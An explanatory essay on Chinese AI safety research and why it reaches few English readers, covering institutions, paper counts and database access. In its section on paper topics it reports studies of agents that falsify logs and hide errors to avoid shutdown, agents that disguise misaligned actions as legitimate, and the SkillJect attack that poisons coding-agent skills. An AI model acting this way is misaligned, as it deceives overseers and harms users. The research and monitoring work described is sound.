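# Chinese-language research on AI risk and safety: who produces it, and why little of it reaches English-speaking readers

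## What counts as Chinese research on AI risk, and who writes it

Chinese research on AI risk is work by people at China's universities, state-backed laboratories, think tanks, standards bodies and companies on how AI systems could do harm and what might prevent it. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, says the country's elite scientists first voiced open concern about the most capable systems, often called frontier AI, around 2020. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who visited China in July 2026, reports in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese groups went from publishing a couple of technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026.

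Alongside the technical papers there are articles in law and philosophy journals, long reports from government think tanks, technical standards and even complete draft laws, and much of that exists only in Chinese. English speakers probably miss some Chinese work because they can't read it, but a lot of it was written in English, so they must miss that work for other reasons.

### Written in Chinese, or written in China

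Chinese-language work is written in Chinese, whoever the author is, while Chinese-authored work is written by people at institutions in China, in any language. The two overlap, but much Chinese-authored work is not written in Chinese.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published FLAMES, a set of test questions that measures how well AI models' answers in Chinese fit human values. The paper describing it is in English, and Kexin Huang and colleagues posted it online for free. If few English-speaking readers have heard of FLAMES, a lack of translation is not the reason.

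In November 2023, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a report on the governance of large AI models. The risks it lists range from sexist stereotypes to AI-assisted cyberattacks to humans losing control of AI. The report has no English title of its own. The one in circulation, "Large Model Governance Blue Paper Report", is a translation given in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Readers who don't know Chinese could hardly search for the report, let alone read it, so in this case translation does determine whether it reaches them.

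The choice of language seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the person. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the last author of *R²AI*, a 2025 paper in English on "resistant and resilient" AI. He also gave a speech in Chinese at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, arguing that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". Labenz treats that line as the organising idea of Chinese AI safety, but the notes to his episode record no official English version of the speech.

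### Kinds of work and where they appear

| Kind of work | Usual language | Usual place of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | English | Open preprint servers, international conferences |
| Journal articles in law and philosophy | Chinese | Chinese academic journals, which readers find through CNKI, the main Chinese database of journals and theses |
| Think-tank reports | Chinese | The think tank's own website, and WeChat, the messaging app on which Chinese institutions post announcements |
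| Standards and technical guidance | Chinese, sometimes with an official English title or version | The standards committee's website |
| Draft laws by scholars | Chinese | Released by the scholars or their institutions |
| Company test results | English or Chinese, where they exist at all | Technical reports that accompany a new model |

English readers can easily mistake Chinese standards and draft laws for binding law. In the talk *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI to voluntary standards. Voluntary standards can still matter in practice. Companies must assess their own generative AI services before registering them, and the requirements for that self-assessment largely follow a technical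 document from a standards committee.

The draft AI laws come from academics. One team worked under the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, and another under Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. A third group, at Nanjing University, has since written one too, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's English newsletter, AI Safety in China. The legislature has adopted none of these proposals.

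### The producers

Labenz argues that Western AI safety grew out of small nonprofits in which a few people with an unpopular idea found a wealthy patron. He found no such nonprofit sector in China, where universities do the equivalent work. State-backed institutions do much of the rest. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) points out that safety is not the main job of any of the largest ones.

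Tsinghua University in Beijing covers the widest range. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, is a dean there. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, under the policy scholar Xue Lan, does policy research and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. Peking University's best-known contribution is a 2021 paper co-authored by Gao Wen, a dean there who has lectured the Politburo on AI. He and his co-authors warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself far past human ability, would by default end in catastrophe. At Fudan University in Shanghai, computer scientists wrote a much-discussed 2024 paper in English on AI systems that copy themselves. Fudan also has a centre for AI governance whose staff publish commentary in English, such as *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and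 Yuan, 2026).

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research, according to ChinaTalk. It also trains its own models, as does the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which gets its funding from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* rates BAAI's meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists above its technical safety work.

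CAICT writes reports, runs a large industry alliance, and has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes the AI safety standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260's framework on AI risk as the product of a coalition of regulators, academics and companies, so a TC260 document doesn't have a single author the way a paper does.

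Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who often speaks abroad about extreme risks, leads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. He also announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found in 2024 that the network's website existed only in English, and its survey treats that as a reason to doubt that the network is a real hub of activity inside China, which seems fair.

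The companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Sheehan found in 2024 that they published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts. Concordia AI tests models and advises on policy, and much of what English-speaking readers know about everyone else on this list comes from its reports.

These categories overlap. Zhou Bowen runs a laboratory that publishes in English and also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. Xue Lan co-authored an English paper on extreme AI risks with Western scientists and chaired the expert committee behind a 2021 Chinese government document on AI ethics. Sheehan notes that academics in China sit on the government's advisory bodies and have more say in policy than academics in the United States. So a professor's Chinese report or speech can be better evidence of where policy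 is going than their English papers, even if the papers are better science.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to pick one. English uses "safety" mostly for harm that a system causes by accident or through its own behaviour, and "security" mostly for protection against an adversary.

In February 2024 TC260 issued 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, literally "generative AI service *anquan* basic requirements". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title as "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, call it the "Gen. AI Security Requirements".

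A good part of the text concerns what a chatbot may say. The main risks include content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and providers must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. Readers of the "safety" version will probably expect tests for dangerous abilities, like those the British and American AI safety institutes run, while readers of the "security" version will expect material on hackers, stolen data and protected servers. The text does cover some dangerous abilities, since providers should watch for models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, but Ng observes that it sets no concrete tests for them.

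*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, and Sheehan writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't settle which. Often the context does settle it. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and Sheehan inferred the meaning from the neighbouring items on the list, which were disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. The rules on AI-generated content were in a separate section. He concluded that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, though which threats remained unclear. Analysts still disagree about what the word means in official documents.

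English titles chosen in China don't always make a paper's subject clear. Gao's 2021 paper on runaway self-improvement is titled "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" in English, and a reader searching for "AI safety" could easily miss it. The Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence", *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", a label that fits an ordinary chatbot.

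### Loss of control

Loss of control, in Chinese *shikong* (失控), is a situation in which AI systems act outside effective human oversight. One example would be a model that copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. The Chinese term combines the characters for "lose" and "control", and also describes a skidding car or an unruly crowd.

That breadth leaves room for argument about who should control what. Chinese leaders have for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan reads older uses of that phrase as referring to national security and the state's sovereign control over the technology. The idea that humans must keep control over the machine appears in the 2021 ethics document and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced in October 2023. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi said that "safeguards against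 loss of control must improve" faster as the technology advances. A cynic could interpret this as social control. Labenz considers that reading incomplete rather than wrong, and Xi also talked in the same speech about how people should live alongside machines that think, which would be odd in a speech about censorship alone.

### Five obstacles

At least five obstacles can keep Chinese work from reaching English readers, and a single document can face several of them. Only the third is strictly a language problem.

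1. The work is unpublished. SemiAnalysis, a US research firm, could match a published safety result to only 31 of 857 models from leading Chinese companies, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026). Academic work can go missing as well. Labenz describes a talk in Shanghai on removing hazardous abilities from a model, and searches in English and Chinese turned up no paper behind it.

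2. English databases don't hold it. The work is public in China, but the indexes that foreign researchers search do not list it. For *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the researchers had to search in Mandarin on Google and on Sogou, a Chinese search engine, using two possible translations of "AI Safety Institute" and five different words for testing.

3. It is untranslated. When Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, the university announced it in Chinese. Labenz, who was in the room, could find no English coverage anywhere.

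4. Translators and analysts don't select it. Readers of ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, vote on what he covers next; CAICT's new round of safety tests won the vote behind ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and whatever lost had to wait. Selection also happens among people who need no translation. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese documents in the original languages. They left out think-tank reports because they wanted each country's official and corporate positions, but made an exception for two of the scholars' draft laws. That is a reasonable rule for their question, and it excludes reports like CAICT's however well anyone translates them.

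5. It is distrusted. The case for distrust in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The same organisation's newsletter adds a practical complaint in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* (2025): its staff easily got DeepSeek's model to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. That is good evidence about the model and about the regulators, but it says little about whether a given Fudan or Tsinghua paper is sound. Some readers go further and suspect that Chinese scientists voice worries about AI for foreign consumption. The reply in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is that many of the statements come from speeches to exclusively Chinese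 audiences, on local platforms, with no promotion in English. If this is propaganda aimed at foreigners, nobody has bothered to show it to them.

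## Concordia AI's count of technical safety papers

English-language writers who cite a figure for China's AI safety research usually get it from Concordia AI, whose staff collect technical papers, sort them by subject and post the list online. The collection held over 700 papers from April 2023 through November 2025, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. The Economist, ChinaTalk and Labenz have all used it.

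Most of these papers seem to be in English, so they are a good test of whether language keeps Chinese work from English-speaking readers.

### What the database includes

Under the rules in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a published paper or a preprint (a paper that researchers post online before peer review) counts if it bears on frontier AI safety, studies frontier models, and has substantial contributions from Chinese authors. Frontier models here are mostly large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research.

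That last rule, which Concordia chose to keep the dataset clearly defined, excludes many papers on the safety of smaller models. The omission matters most for interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Interpretability made up a small share of the papers in 2024, but Concordia notes that much of this work in China uses smaller models, so the database can't be used to measure how much of it there is.

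The report also leaves out autonomous weapons and most security research, such as work on protecting a model's files from theft. It does include research on making models resist adversarial attacks, and on people using AI for cyberattacks or to develop biological or chemical weapons.

"Chinese" is a loose label here. One of the leading groups in 2024 belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company. Another belonged to ByteDance, but its researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. A language barrier is unlikely to keep English-speaking readers from finding these groups' papers.

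A broader definition of AI safety research gives a much higher count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a machine learning model to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns in a huge collection of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, 12% of which had authors at Chinese organisations. That is roughly 5,400 articles, several times Concordia's total, though most of the period predates Concordia's database. ETO warns that its definition is very broad and that its model sometimes picks out irrelevant articles. Neither count is wrong, but a figure for China's safety papers is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

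### How the count has grown

Concordia AI released the latest edition of its report on 14 July 2026. The 2026 figures below come from that edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 a month on average | 13, on a list from October 2023 |
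| The following six months, to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 a month on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 in the month | No figure |
| April 2026 | 57 in the month | 28, in the July 2026 report |

The first two rows are averages over several months, while the last two are single months, which are noisier because researchers tend to post papers in batches around conference deadlines. The growth still looks real when checked against the running total. The first thirteen months come to about 130 papers, so the other 570 or so must have appeared in the nineteen months to November 2025. That is about 30 a month, which is consistent with the 36 in June 2025.

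The comparison with American output is much less clear. On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz puts the output of the United States or the English-speaking world at 50 to a few hundred papers a month, but he got that range by asking AI chatbots for a rough estimate. He also says that counting papers isn't a great measure.

The number of key groups is harder to interpret than the number of papers. Concordia treats the last two or three people named on each paper as "anchor" authors, assuming that they guided the research. A group is "key" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the dataset. When Concordia introduced this stricter rule in 2024, it dropped five of the thirteen groups on its earlier list, added four, and merged two at Tsinghua because Professor Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. The list therefore fell to eleven groups, while the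 number of papers published each month more than doubled.

With a fixed threshold, more groups reach three papers as the total number of papers grows, even if no new laboratory opens. If Concordia kept the same rule in 2026, some of the rise from 11 groups to 28 comes from the growth in papers.

Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, according to EconoTimes. Universities also dominated the 2024 list, which included Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Most of the groups on that list were in Beijing or Shanghai. Shanghai AI Laboratory's share, a tenth of the total, would have been five or six papers in April 2026.

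Concordia AI also tried to judge quality. In 2024 it found that eight of the eleven groups had an anchor author who had received a best-paper award or nomination at a leading machine learning conference, or was on a list of the top 2% of scientists in their field by citations. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging, but still infers that the groups' future safety work is likely to be good. That seems a bit generous, since an award from earlier in someone's career could be for work unrelated to safety. The honours do show that established researchers have taken up the subject.

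Concordia isn't a neutral party. It wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, and it belongs to the standards working group that the laboratory's director chairs. There is no sign that it inflates the count, and anyone can look through the database and dispute its choices. But much English-language commentary relies on this one organisation's judgement of which papers are relevant.

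### What the papers are about

In the 2024 count, the largest share of papers dealt with alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Others dealt with misuse, robustness against attacks, and testing for dangerous abilities. Researchers at Tianjin University published OpenEval, a set of tests that checks models for signs of "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI studied how well two products used by English speakers, Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, held up against attacks that use images.

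By early 2026 much of the attention had moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use software tools. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, one of several papers on agents summarised by AI Safety in China, tested ten leading models on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. The researchers, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile, found rates of misaligned behaviour above 65% in eight of the models.

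The paper identifies two main triggers. An agent that thought it might be shut down would falsify logs and hide its errors to keep running, and an agent that served a particular person or organisation would bend the rules for them at the expense of others' safety. Better reasoning didn't lower the rate, but it moved the models from strategic deception towards breaking the rules openly and giving reasons for it. The 65% figure is weak evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary office work, because the researchers built these dilemmas so that behaving well meant failing the task. It's still a bad result, since an agent that can't do a job without causing harm should stop.

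A team at Fudan University built AutoControl Arena, a system that creates realistic environments for testing agents. Making one by hand takes a lot of work, while a language model can invent one quickly but may contradict itself, for instance about which files exist. AutoControl Arena therefore uses ordinary code for the parts that must stay consistent, such as files, databases and tool output, and a language model for dialogue and other flexible parts. In these environments, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, whereas stronger agents learned to disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones. If that pattern holds, an evaluator who looks only for obvious damage will rate the stronger agents as safer than they are.

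Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG is meant to help with this. It monitors an agent, flags unsafe behaviour and tries to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory openly released three small versions, along with a test set of 500 human-checked agent interactions covering about 1,575 tools. Its researchers claim that AgentDoG diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are far larger general-purpose models. Others can use the released models and test set to check this claim.

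Other researchers attack agents to find their weak points. The SkillJect paper describes a system that poisons the add-on packages, or "skills", that coding agents install. The system hides malicious code in a helper script and puts innocent-looking instructions in the documentation that lead the agent to run it. This worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for simply inserting a malicious instruction. The paper attributes the difference to safety filters, which catch instructions that look harmful but miss an attack that resembles a normal step in the work. It recommends checking whether a skill's documentation matches what its code does.

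None of these questions is specific to China. Labenz thinks he could find an American counterpart for practically every Chinese paper he came across, and he may well be right. That makes it harder to attribute the neglect of Chinese papers to a difference in interests.

### The language of the papers, and the languages they study

Concordia's account of its method includes no rule about language and no figure for the share of papers in English. The evidence that most are in English is indirect but fairly strong. The database consists of preprints and papers on frontier models, and researchers in this field generally write for international conferences conducted in English. All twelve papers listed in the spring 2026 issue of AI Safety in China have English titles, though this is weak evidence on its own because Chinese journals often print an English title above a Chinese article. Labenz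 also quotes abstracts from two of the 2026 papers, both in English. One of these papers, *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines the gap between a model's compliant surface behaviour and what it represents internally.

If most of the papers are in English, then translation cannot explain why they have few readers abroad.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) measured which languages safety researchers study, not which languages they write in. It found about ten times less safety research on Mandarin than on English, even though Mandarin ranked second among all languages. This doesn't show that there are very few safety papers in Chinese, or that English-speaking researchers ignore them.

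Yong and colleagues searched abstracts from the 2020 to 2024 conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) for the words "safe" or "safety". They read nearly 300 papers, discarded the 28% that weren't about the safety of language models, and recorded which languages each remaining paper covered, regardless of the authors' nationality. A paper from Tsinghua that tests a model with English prompts therefore counts as research on English.

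The tenfold gap is therefore based on a little over 200 papers from one family of conferences. The team chose these conferences because it believed they covered more languages than the big machine learning conferences, so the imbalance could be larger elsewhere. Chinese also appeared mainly in studies of many languages, which rarely discuss any of them in detail. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned which language they studied.

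This gap matters because a model that behaves safely in English may behave less safely in Chinese. Yong and colleagues reproduce harmlessness scores from a 2024 ACL paper in which ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English and 91.9 in Chinese, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 85.4 and 73.5. Those models are old now, but the problem probably remains. FLAMES, Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of test questions in Chinese, is the kind of research the review found scarce.

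### Whether other researchers cite them

Most of the obstacles from the previous section don't apply to these papers. Concordia's database includes only papers already published or posted online, and foreign researchers can find preprints and conference papers with the search tools they already use. The remaining obstacles are that people distrust the papers or don't get round to reading them.

Distrust might lead American researchers to cite a Chinese paper less often than an equally good American one, a pattern known as home bias. At first sight, ETO's citation data on AI safety suggests the opposite. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of all AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 but to 18% of the top-cited ones, which ETO defines as the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. The shares were 30% and 44% for American organisations, and 18% and 17% for European ones.

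This works out to about 15% of articles with a Chinese-affiliated author reaching the top tenth by citations, almost the same rate as for articles with an American-affiliated author, and about 9% of European articles. The Chinese share is half again as large among top-cited articles as among all articles, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers everywhere were ignoring Chinese safety work. When ETO counts only highly cited articles, the Chinese Academy of Sciences enters the top ten organisations.

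ETO's selection suits this question well. It includes only articles with English titles and abstracts, so the comparison is mostly between papers that English speakers could find and read.

These figures don't rule out home bias, though. An article by a Chinese and an American author counts for both countries, and such joint work may account for some of the Chinese success. The figures also don't show who cited the papers. China has many AI researchers, and if they cite each other heavily, a paper could reach the top tenth while hardly anyone in the United States reads it. Settling the question would require counting only citations from outside China and comparing papers on the same topic, from the same year and of similar quality. ETO's data also stop at the end of 2023, when Concordia's database was only nine months old, and cover a much broader field than frontier safety. Still, they're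 enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says foreign researchers shun Chinese safety papers.

Some Chinese papers have reached English-speaking readers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a ByteDance paper on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. The paper was about "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget particular things. ByteDance's safety researchers were in the United States, so personal contacts may have helped.

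Citations only show what researchers do, because journalists, officials and interested members of the public don't cite papers. For these other readers, the most likely obstacle is the amount of reading. Labenz was motivated enough to fly to Beijing for the opening of Tsinghua's safety hub and devote a good part of a long episode to the subject. Yet he told his listeners that so many papers would be very difficult to summarise, and instead gave them a sample of titles and the opening sentences of two abstracts. One of the two papers, *SafeSeek*, was free online in English, but he said he hadn't studied it and couldn't judge whether it was any good.

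## Journal articles in Chinese that English databases miss

Chinese scholars of law and philosophy publish mostly in Chinese journals, so their work on AI is behind a language barrier that mostly doesn't affect the technical papers. It is also harder to count. Concordia AI has a public list of technical papers, but estimates of China's total AI research depend heavily on whether the database used includes Chinese journals.

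### How the choice of database changes the count

A comparison by researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, shows the size of the gap between English and Chinese databases. For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) searched Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations, for articles on 64 AI topics. "Machine learning" returned 4,365 articles with authors at Chinese institutions. The same term in Chinese (机器学习) returned 10,733 results on CNKI.

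CNKI returned about 2.5 times as many results as Scopus, which Ish and colleagues loosely call "rough parity" between the English and Chinese literatures. If no article appeared in both databases, Scopus held only 29% of the combined total. The two searches aren't perfectly matched, because CNKI also holds theses, conference papers and government reports, so some of its extra results may not be journal articles.

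Leaving out Chinese-language work can also change the conclusions. In the Scopus data, China's yearly output on these topics caught up with that of the United States between 2008 and 2009, after growing by about 34% a year while American output grew by about 11%. If Chinese-language articles had always outnumbered English ones on every topic by the same ratio as in machine learning, China's total would have been about three and a half times as large. At those growth rates, it would have matched the American total six or seven years earlier, around 2002. That date is only an illustration, because the ratio must have varied, but a count based on English articles will tend to date China's rise too late.

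Ish and colleagues also warn that the Chinese-language articles may cover a different mix of topics. For AI risk, the mix matters more than the total number of articles. If Chinese engineers write in English and Chinese philosophers write in Chinese, someone who relies on an English database could conclude that China has plenty of engineers but hardly any philosophers working on AI safety.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs ETO, tried to measure the effect directly in the data brief *Counting AI Research*. CSET merged CNKI with five mainly English-language sources, removed duplicates, and compared publication trends with and without CNKI. This is a better test than the RAND comparison because only the coverage changes.

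Most comparisons between databases differ in more than the database used. In its advice on measuring research, CSET compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which had used Web of Science, one of the English-language sources. ASPI found that China had produced more of the highly cited papers on machine learning from 2018 to 2022, while CSET put the United States ahead, even though CSET's corpus was the one that included the Chinese journals. But the two organisations also used different methods to choose relevant papers, rank citations and divide credit for joint papers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the choice of corpus mattered.

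Including more Chinese-language articles would not necessarily improve China's position in a ranking by citations. CSET found that, across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10% of those without. Most articles in Chinese journals presumably have no foreign co-authors.

In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot found that the results of a simple model of national competition in AI also depended strongly on the datasets and the definition of AI research. In a recent example, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) calculated countries' shares of AI publications from OpenAlex, a large open index of research. OpenAlex is one of the five sources behind ETO's corpus, and ETO reports that many Chinese journals are in none of the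 five, so Hung's figures for China must omit those journals.

### When the Chinese journals dropped out

Many readers see CSET's figures through Our World in Data, a website that turns research data into charts. The notes to two of its charts, *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025, updated in April) and *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025, updated in October), describe the data as "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". According to the notes to the April 2026 edition of *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), the data covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals are missing.

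The coverage probably changed in late 2023, about two years before the winter of 2025–26, when these notes suggest it did. All three editions draw on CSET's Merged Academic Corpus, and ETO's *Documentation* for that corpus records new underlying sources on 22 November 2023. CNKI isn't among the five current sources. The change log doesn't give a date for CNKI's removal, so 2023 is an inference, but it fits CSET's account of losing access that year. If it's right, the 2025 notes were already misleading when they appeared, though not strictly false, because the corpus still contains some publications in Chinese (about 3% of its abstracts are in that language).

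ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the tool that tracks publication trends, counts an article as English-language if it has an English title or abstract. An article can therefore count as English even if English speakers can read only its abstract. Articles with neither are excluded.

None of these counts measures how many Chinese-language articles concern AI risk. ETO does label articles on AI safety, but only after a computer model identifies them as AI research from their English titles or abstracts. It therefore can't label a philosophy article whose record is entirely in Chinese, however relevant the article is. As a result, ETO's count of safety articles is almost no guide to what Chinese scholars write for each other.

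### Foreign access to CNKI

CNKI is the obvious place to look instead. According to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, it holds over 8,500 periodicals and an estimated 95% of all academic literature in Chinese. The article's author, a China scholar whose fieldwork ended when the pandemic began, wrote a new dissertation largely from CNKI and one other database. Researchers in the field have learned to download anything useful immediately in case it is unavailable later.

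In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a security review of CNKI, citing personal information in the database and sensitive material on industry and technology. Foreign subscribers learned of the consequences the following March, when Kyoto University Library's *Suspension of the use of Chinese Doctoral and Master Dissertation (CDMD)* (2023) said that readers would lose access to theses on 1 April. It gave China's rules on sending data abroad as the reason.

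According to Ithaka S+R, four CNKI collections closed to foreign users: theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census. The journals, the largest collection, stayed open. The closures lasted about a year. Access began to return in mid-March 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library. *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023, since updated), from CNKI's American distributor, East View, lists theses, conference proceedings, legal materials and Chinese standards among the content available again by April 2024.

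Foreign scholars whose libraries subscribed to CNKI could therefore still read its journal articles on AI law or ethics during the closures. They may have lost access to some doctoral theses on AI risk for a year, but that can't explain why so few English speakers know the journal literature.

People disagree about why China blocked foreign access to the journal portal. The official explanation was data security, and Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* mentions a reported order from the security services to stop sensitive information leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal attributed China's wider restrictions on open data partly to Beijing's alarm at American think-tank reports. One of these was a CSET brief that used thousands of purchasing records to study the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips, according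 to BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*.

These explanations are compatible, since a government that had just seen foreigners learn about its army from purchasing records would have good reason to want a data security review. The return of the theses in 2024 suggests that the review was more than a pretext, at least for libraries.

CSET seems to have lost more access than the libraries did. Its director of external affairs is quoted in CSET's *U.S. Think-Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* as saying that it heard in March about changes to its CNKI access. ETO still says that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to Chinese journals, and blames "Chinese policies" without giving details. Libraries pay for people to open articles one at a time, whereas ETO needs the records of millions of articles in bulk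 to feed into its models. Probably the first kind of access survived and the second didn't, which would explain the difference, though ETO doesn't say so.

CSET researchers argued in TIME that the restrictions would backfire on China, because careful analysts would lose their evidence while alarmists, who rely on little evidence, would continue as before. CSET has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it still seems right for AI risk, because Chinese journals are some of the best evidence that scholars in China worry about the same things as scholars elsewhere.

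Individual readers face smaller obstacles. *中国の雑誌記事・論文の探し方* (2026), a guide by Japan's National Diet Library to finding Chinese articles, says that anyone can search CNKI for free and pays only to read the full text. Wanfang, a rival database with more than 8,800 Chinese journals, is also free to search but has readers register before opening an article. Both are of little use to a reader who doesn't know Chinese, because searching them means typing in Chinese words.

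The same guide describes an alternative for Japanese readers called JSTChina, a database that lets them search in Japanese for the titles and abstracts of some 2.29 million articles from about 770 Chinese journals of science, technology and medicine. It doesn't translate the articles themselves, but it lets readers see what exists and decide what is worth translating. It would be less help with AI ethics, since it leaves out philosophy and law.

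Government websites are a bigger problem than journals. Kim's Korean newspaper report, *'인터넷 역만리장성' 쌓는 중국…자국 사이트 외국접근 막아*, describes a Dutch study that tested access to about 13,000 Chinese government sites from 14 countries. More than half failed to load normally from abroad, while over 91% worked from Shanghai. About a tenth of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Asking the people behind the documents may not help much either. Swissinfo's *Why Swiss China scholars can’t build the China expertise they need* reports that Swiss researchers found their Chinese colleagues less willing to talk to foreigners than before, unless a major university backed the project or the topic wasn't sensitive.

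### One article on strong AI

In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen warned of an intelligence explosion. The paper is free online, and its English title and abstract let English databases list it easily. But the full text is in Chinese, which most English speakers can't read.

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021) has seven authors. The last two listed are Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led BAAI, and Gao. The article appeared in June 2021 in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which also paid for the work through a consulting project on the *anquan* and "independent control" of new-generation AI. "Independent control" usually refers to China's control over its own technology, so the project is an unexpected source for an article about machines that escape human control.

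The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, "strong AI", where the English one has "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Liu and colleagues use the term to mean one system that can handle all kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas ordinary "weak" AI needs a new system for each kind. They expect AGI to run on brain-like computers, and think that within about 20 years scientists may map brains in enough detail to design such machines. They complain that researchers and companies in China concentrate on developing AI and give little attention to making AGI safe.

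They identify three sources of danger:

- **Nobody can fully explain how the model works.** A diagnostic system may be right most of the time, but a doctor who can't see which facts about the patient led to the diagnosis can't fully trust it, or know whether some interference has corrupted it.
- **Algorithms and hardware fail.** The article's examples are a European rocket lost because a number was too large for the hardware, and a Wall Street "flash crash" that it blames on false assumptions in trading software.
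- **A machine with a will of its own may be uncontrollable.** People can control the system they first build, but if it can design the rules by which it develops, it may improve itself repeatedly until it is far beyond human understanding.

Liu and colleagues then ask how anyone could assess these dangers in advance. For capability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human skills as a landscape and computers' abilities as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because machines then do the research. Motives are harder to judge, since an AI that obeys while it's weak may stop obeying once it's strong.

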